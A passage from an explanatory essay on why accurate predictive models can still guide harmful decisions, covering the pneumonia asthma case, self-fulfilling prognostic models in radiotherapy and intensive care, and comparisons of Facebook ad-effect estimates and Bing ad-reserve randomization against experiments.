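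Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients too get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term from the model, but needs outside knowledge to tell whether the disease or the care explains the lower risk.

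The reason asthmatics died less often is less certain than retellings of the story suggest. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides for a talk, *Transparent ML*, that asthmatics often seek care sooner. If intensive care explains all of their advantage, sending them home would be dangerous, but any part that comes from arriving earlier in the illness would remain wherever the hospital treated them. Records of who died can't separate the two effects, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical.

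Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) says it is good for health insurers but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer needs to predict deaths under existing care, whereas the hospital intends to change that care.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

The project's researchers caught the asthma rule because they could read it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital can miss an unreadable model's mistakes even if it checks the model's predictions after putting it into use.

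In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most.

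In a hypothetical example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their six-month survival rate from 20% to 40%. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The model learns from records in which everyone was treated, so it predicts a survival probability of 0.40 for the first group and 0.70 for the second. The centre treats anyone whose predicted probability is above 0.50.

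| Policy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival overall | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (the old policy) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours (the new policy) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Treat only fast-growing tumours | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, 100 more patients per 1,000 die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC rises because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and more of them do when they go untreated. Survival is no better than if no one were treated, although half the patients still suffer the side effects. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have halved the number of treatments without reducing survival.

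AUC can also fall when a model improves outcomes. Suppose the centre had previously treated no one and now used the model to treat the patients with the worst prognosis. Survival would rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but AUC would drop from 0.75 to 0.65. A centre that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time, the blood pressure doesn't fall and the warning looks like a false alarm.

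Calibration is a different check, and it would detect the change in the radiotherapy case. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Under the new policy, only 20% of those patients do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if acting on it makes no difference, either because no group's treatment changes or because the treatment has no effect where it does change. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment was therefore useless for choosing treatments. Poor calibration after deployment could mean harm or benefit, and finding out which requires looking at patients' outcomes.

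The proofs cover a simplified setting in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated everyone or no one. In simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so their work doesn't show how often hospitals have deployed such models. Some hospitals' practices do make the problem possible. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients expected to do badly.

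### Retraining can make the mistake permanent

Engineers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy case, the retrained model would predict 0.20 and 0.70, which are correct under the new policy. The centre would go on treating the same patients, and the calibration alarm would stop.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example from intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. For a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, a model predicts a 9% chance. Such patients no longer get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%, and better ECMO technology can't change that figure because no one in this group receives ECMO.

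Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can lead to an optimal policy, but their proof doesn't apply here because it requires a model that tries each action at least some of the time.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop a prediction from falling towards zero, but it wouldn't have prevented the original mistake in the radiotherapy case, because the first model there correctly predicted survival under treatment. Going back to the old records would restore the predictions of 0.40 and 0.70, and the centre would again withhold treatment from the wrong group.

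The centre needs to know how each group does with and without radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment. But the centre's old records contain no untreated patients, so statistical adjustment can't show how patients would do without radiotherapy. If the centre gave radiotherapy to a random tenth of the patients it now excludes, then out of 500 patients with fast-growing tumours, about 20 of the 50 treated (40%) would survive, compared with 90 of the 450 untreated (20%). That difference is nearly three standard errors, so the centre would probably notice it.

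Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole model by randomly choosing which caregivers have access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard but point out that they are expensive and sometimes unethical, and that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also write that there is little evidence so far that prognostic models improve outcomes in intensive care.

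### Advertising estimates checked against trials

Advertisers can withhold an ad from randomly chosen people with little ethical concern, so online advertising is a good place to test whether a very detailed log can replace an experiment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) ran this test in *Close Enough?* with 663 randomised trials on Facebook in the United States, from November 2019 to March 2020. The median trial included about 7.3 million users.

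In each trial, Facebook kept the ads away from a random control group. To imitate an advertiser who had run no trial, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people who saw the ad with people who were eligible to see it but didn't. These two groups differ, partly because Facebook's ad auction takes into account how likely each person is to respond.

To correct for the differences, Gordon and colleagues used more than 5,000 features of each user, including earlier purchases and Facebook's estimates of how likely the user was to respond. They tried two methods based on neural networks. Matching compares people who had a similar estimated probability of seeing the ad. Double machine learning also predicts how each person would respond, and combines the two predictions to limit the bias from errors in either.

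The results are in terms of lift, the percentage by which an ad raises some outcome among the people who see it. If 1,000 of them would have bought the product anyway and 1,050 do, the lift is 5%. These are medians across the trials:

| Outcome | Lift in the trial | Lift by matching | Lift by double machine learning | Error of double machine learning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 |
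| Adding to the shopping cart | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 |
| Buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 |

The typical error was several times larger than the ad's effect. Chance doesn't explain this, since about three-quarters of the double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the trial results. Still, in roughly four out of five cases, each method came closer to the trial result than a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad.

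Errors of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose a program buys more advertising whenever the estimated lift in purchases is above 10%, the point at which a campaign pays for itself. If a campaign's true lift is 5% but the estimate is 24%, the program would keep buying at a loss. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work by Blake and colleagues, who found that estimates made without experiments can lead to very poor spending decisions in search advertising.

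Gordon and colleagues think the data were more to blame than the methods. Reweighting would require the probabilities with which the software made its choices, and these depend on competing bids, remaining budgets and constantly changing estimates about each user. Platforms typically don't keep all of this data, and Gordon and colleagues doubt that the platforms could justify the cost of keeping it.

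An earlier comparison, first published in 2019, used 15 Facebook trials. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, report that in half of these trials the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, whichever method they used. The larger study had far more trials, more data on each user and more flexible models, but its estimates were still poor. It covers only advertisers who chose to run trials, who may differ from other advertisers. Even so, the advertising evidence is much stronger than the pneumonia case because the right answer is known.

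### Small random changes in a live system

A company that controls an advertising system can make its own logs more informative. Bottou, Peters and colleagues did this with the system that places ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing (*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, 2012).

They began with a question that ordinary logs answer badly. The system estimates the probability that a user will click each ad. Should its estimate for the second ad on a page take into account how attractive the first one is? In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked the second ad at these rates:

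| Estimate for the first ad | All pages | Low estimate for the second ad | High estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, the second ad gets more clicks when the first ad is attractive, but it gets fewer within each column on the right. Bottou and colleagues suggest that people looking for something to buy click more on every ad, which hides the competition between the two. The differences are small and could be due to chance, so the table is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about users.

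They also argue that adding the first ad's estimate would probably make the click predictions more accurate but lose money. The new model would lower the estimates for second ads on pages where users want to buy something. More of these ads would then fall below the reserve, the minimum score for a place above the search results, and end up in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them.

To find out what changing the reserves would do, Bottou and colleagues varied them at random. For each page the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks. They could then estimate the results of a different setting by reweighting the pages:

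estimated clicks per page = average of [clicks × P(multiplier under the new setting) / P(multiplier under the actual setting)]

If the new setting lowers the reserves by 18% on average, a page with a random multiplier of 0.7 gets a weight of about 1.6, and one with a multiplier of 1.3 gets a weight of about 0.4. Bottou and colleagues checked the method by lowering the reserves by about 18% on a separate set of pages, and the estimates closely matched the measurements. The random variation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

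Like other randomised actions, randomised multipliers work without any model of why people click, but Bottou and colleagues used some causal knowledge to get more precise estimates. Users see the ads but not the scores behind them, so two multipliers that produce the same arrangement of ads must lead to the same clicks. Bottou and colleagues used this knowledge in their analysis, but the ad-placement system didn't need it.

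The estimates become very uncertain outside the range of reserves that the system tried. They also leave out the reactions of users and advertisers, because the multiplier changed from page to page and nobody could adapt to it. If the reserves stayed low for months, users might learn to ignore the ads and advertisers might change their bids.

### Acting well through constant testing

The Bing system supports the view that a policy can do without an explicit causal model if its owners keep experimenting. Bing's engineers could show a new version of the system to a random group of users, wait a couple of months and keep whichever version did better. Such tests are slow and require fully implementing each change. Small random variations are more efficient because the same records can be used to compare many settings, and Bottou and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm can soundly choose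 the setting that would have done best.

Some systems can tolerate much more randomness. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes software that chooses which products to show in a banner ad. The software randomises their placement aggressively because a poorly chosen product does little harm. The same amount of exploration would do much more harm in web search, and in medicine a bad choice can kill a patient.

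The more recent Facebook trials suggest that a system can act usefully even when the effects of its actions can't be determined from its logs. Facebook ranked ads partly by the estimated probability that a user would respond. That probability is high for someone who was going to buy the product anyway, so it doesn't measure the difference the ad would make. Yet 1,160 of the 1,673 results from the 663 trials showed a significant positive effect. The trials compared ads with no ads, so we can't tell from them whether the system chose the best audience. A system that ranked people by the ad's effect on them might have done much better.

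The Bing data are from 2013 or earlier and the Facebook trials ended in March 2020, so neither shows how today's advertising systems learn.

### Which failures come to light

Cases like these can't be used to estimate how often policies without causal models fail. The asthma pattern was noticed because one of several models happened to be readable and its rule contradicted what doctors knew. A misleading rule that matched their expectations, for example that some group of patients was beyond help, might have gone unnoticed.

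Self-fulfilling predictions are especially hard to detect from records. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a hospital withholds treatment from a patient it expects to die, and the patient dies, the record doesn't show whether treatment would have saved them. Successes are also hard to count, because a helpful model can look inaccurate.

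It's also hard to say what a causal model would have changed. In the pneumonia project, the people who rejected the networks had their own causal knowledge, and nobody ran the networks to see how many asthmatics they would have sent home. The Facebook trials measured the effect of ads but didn't compare two ways of choosing who sees them. None of these studies included a direct test, which would randomly assign some hospitals a policy based on predicted risk and others a policy based on the estimated effect of treatment, with the same patient data available to both.
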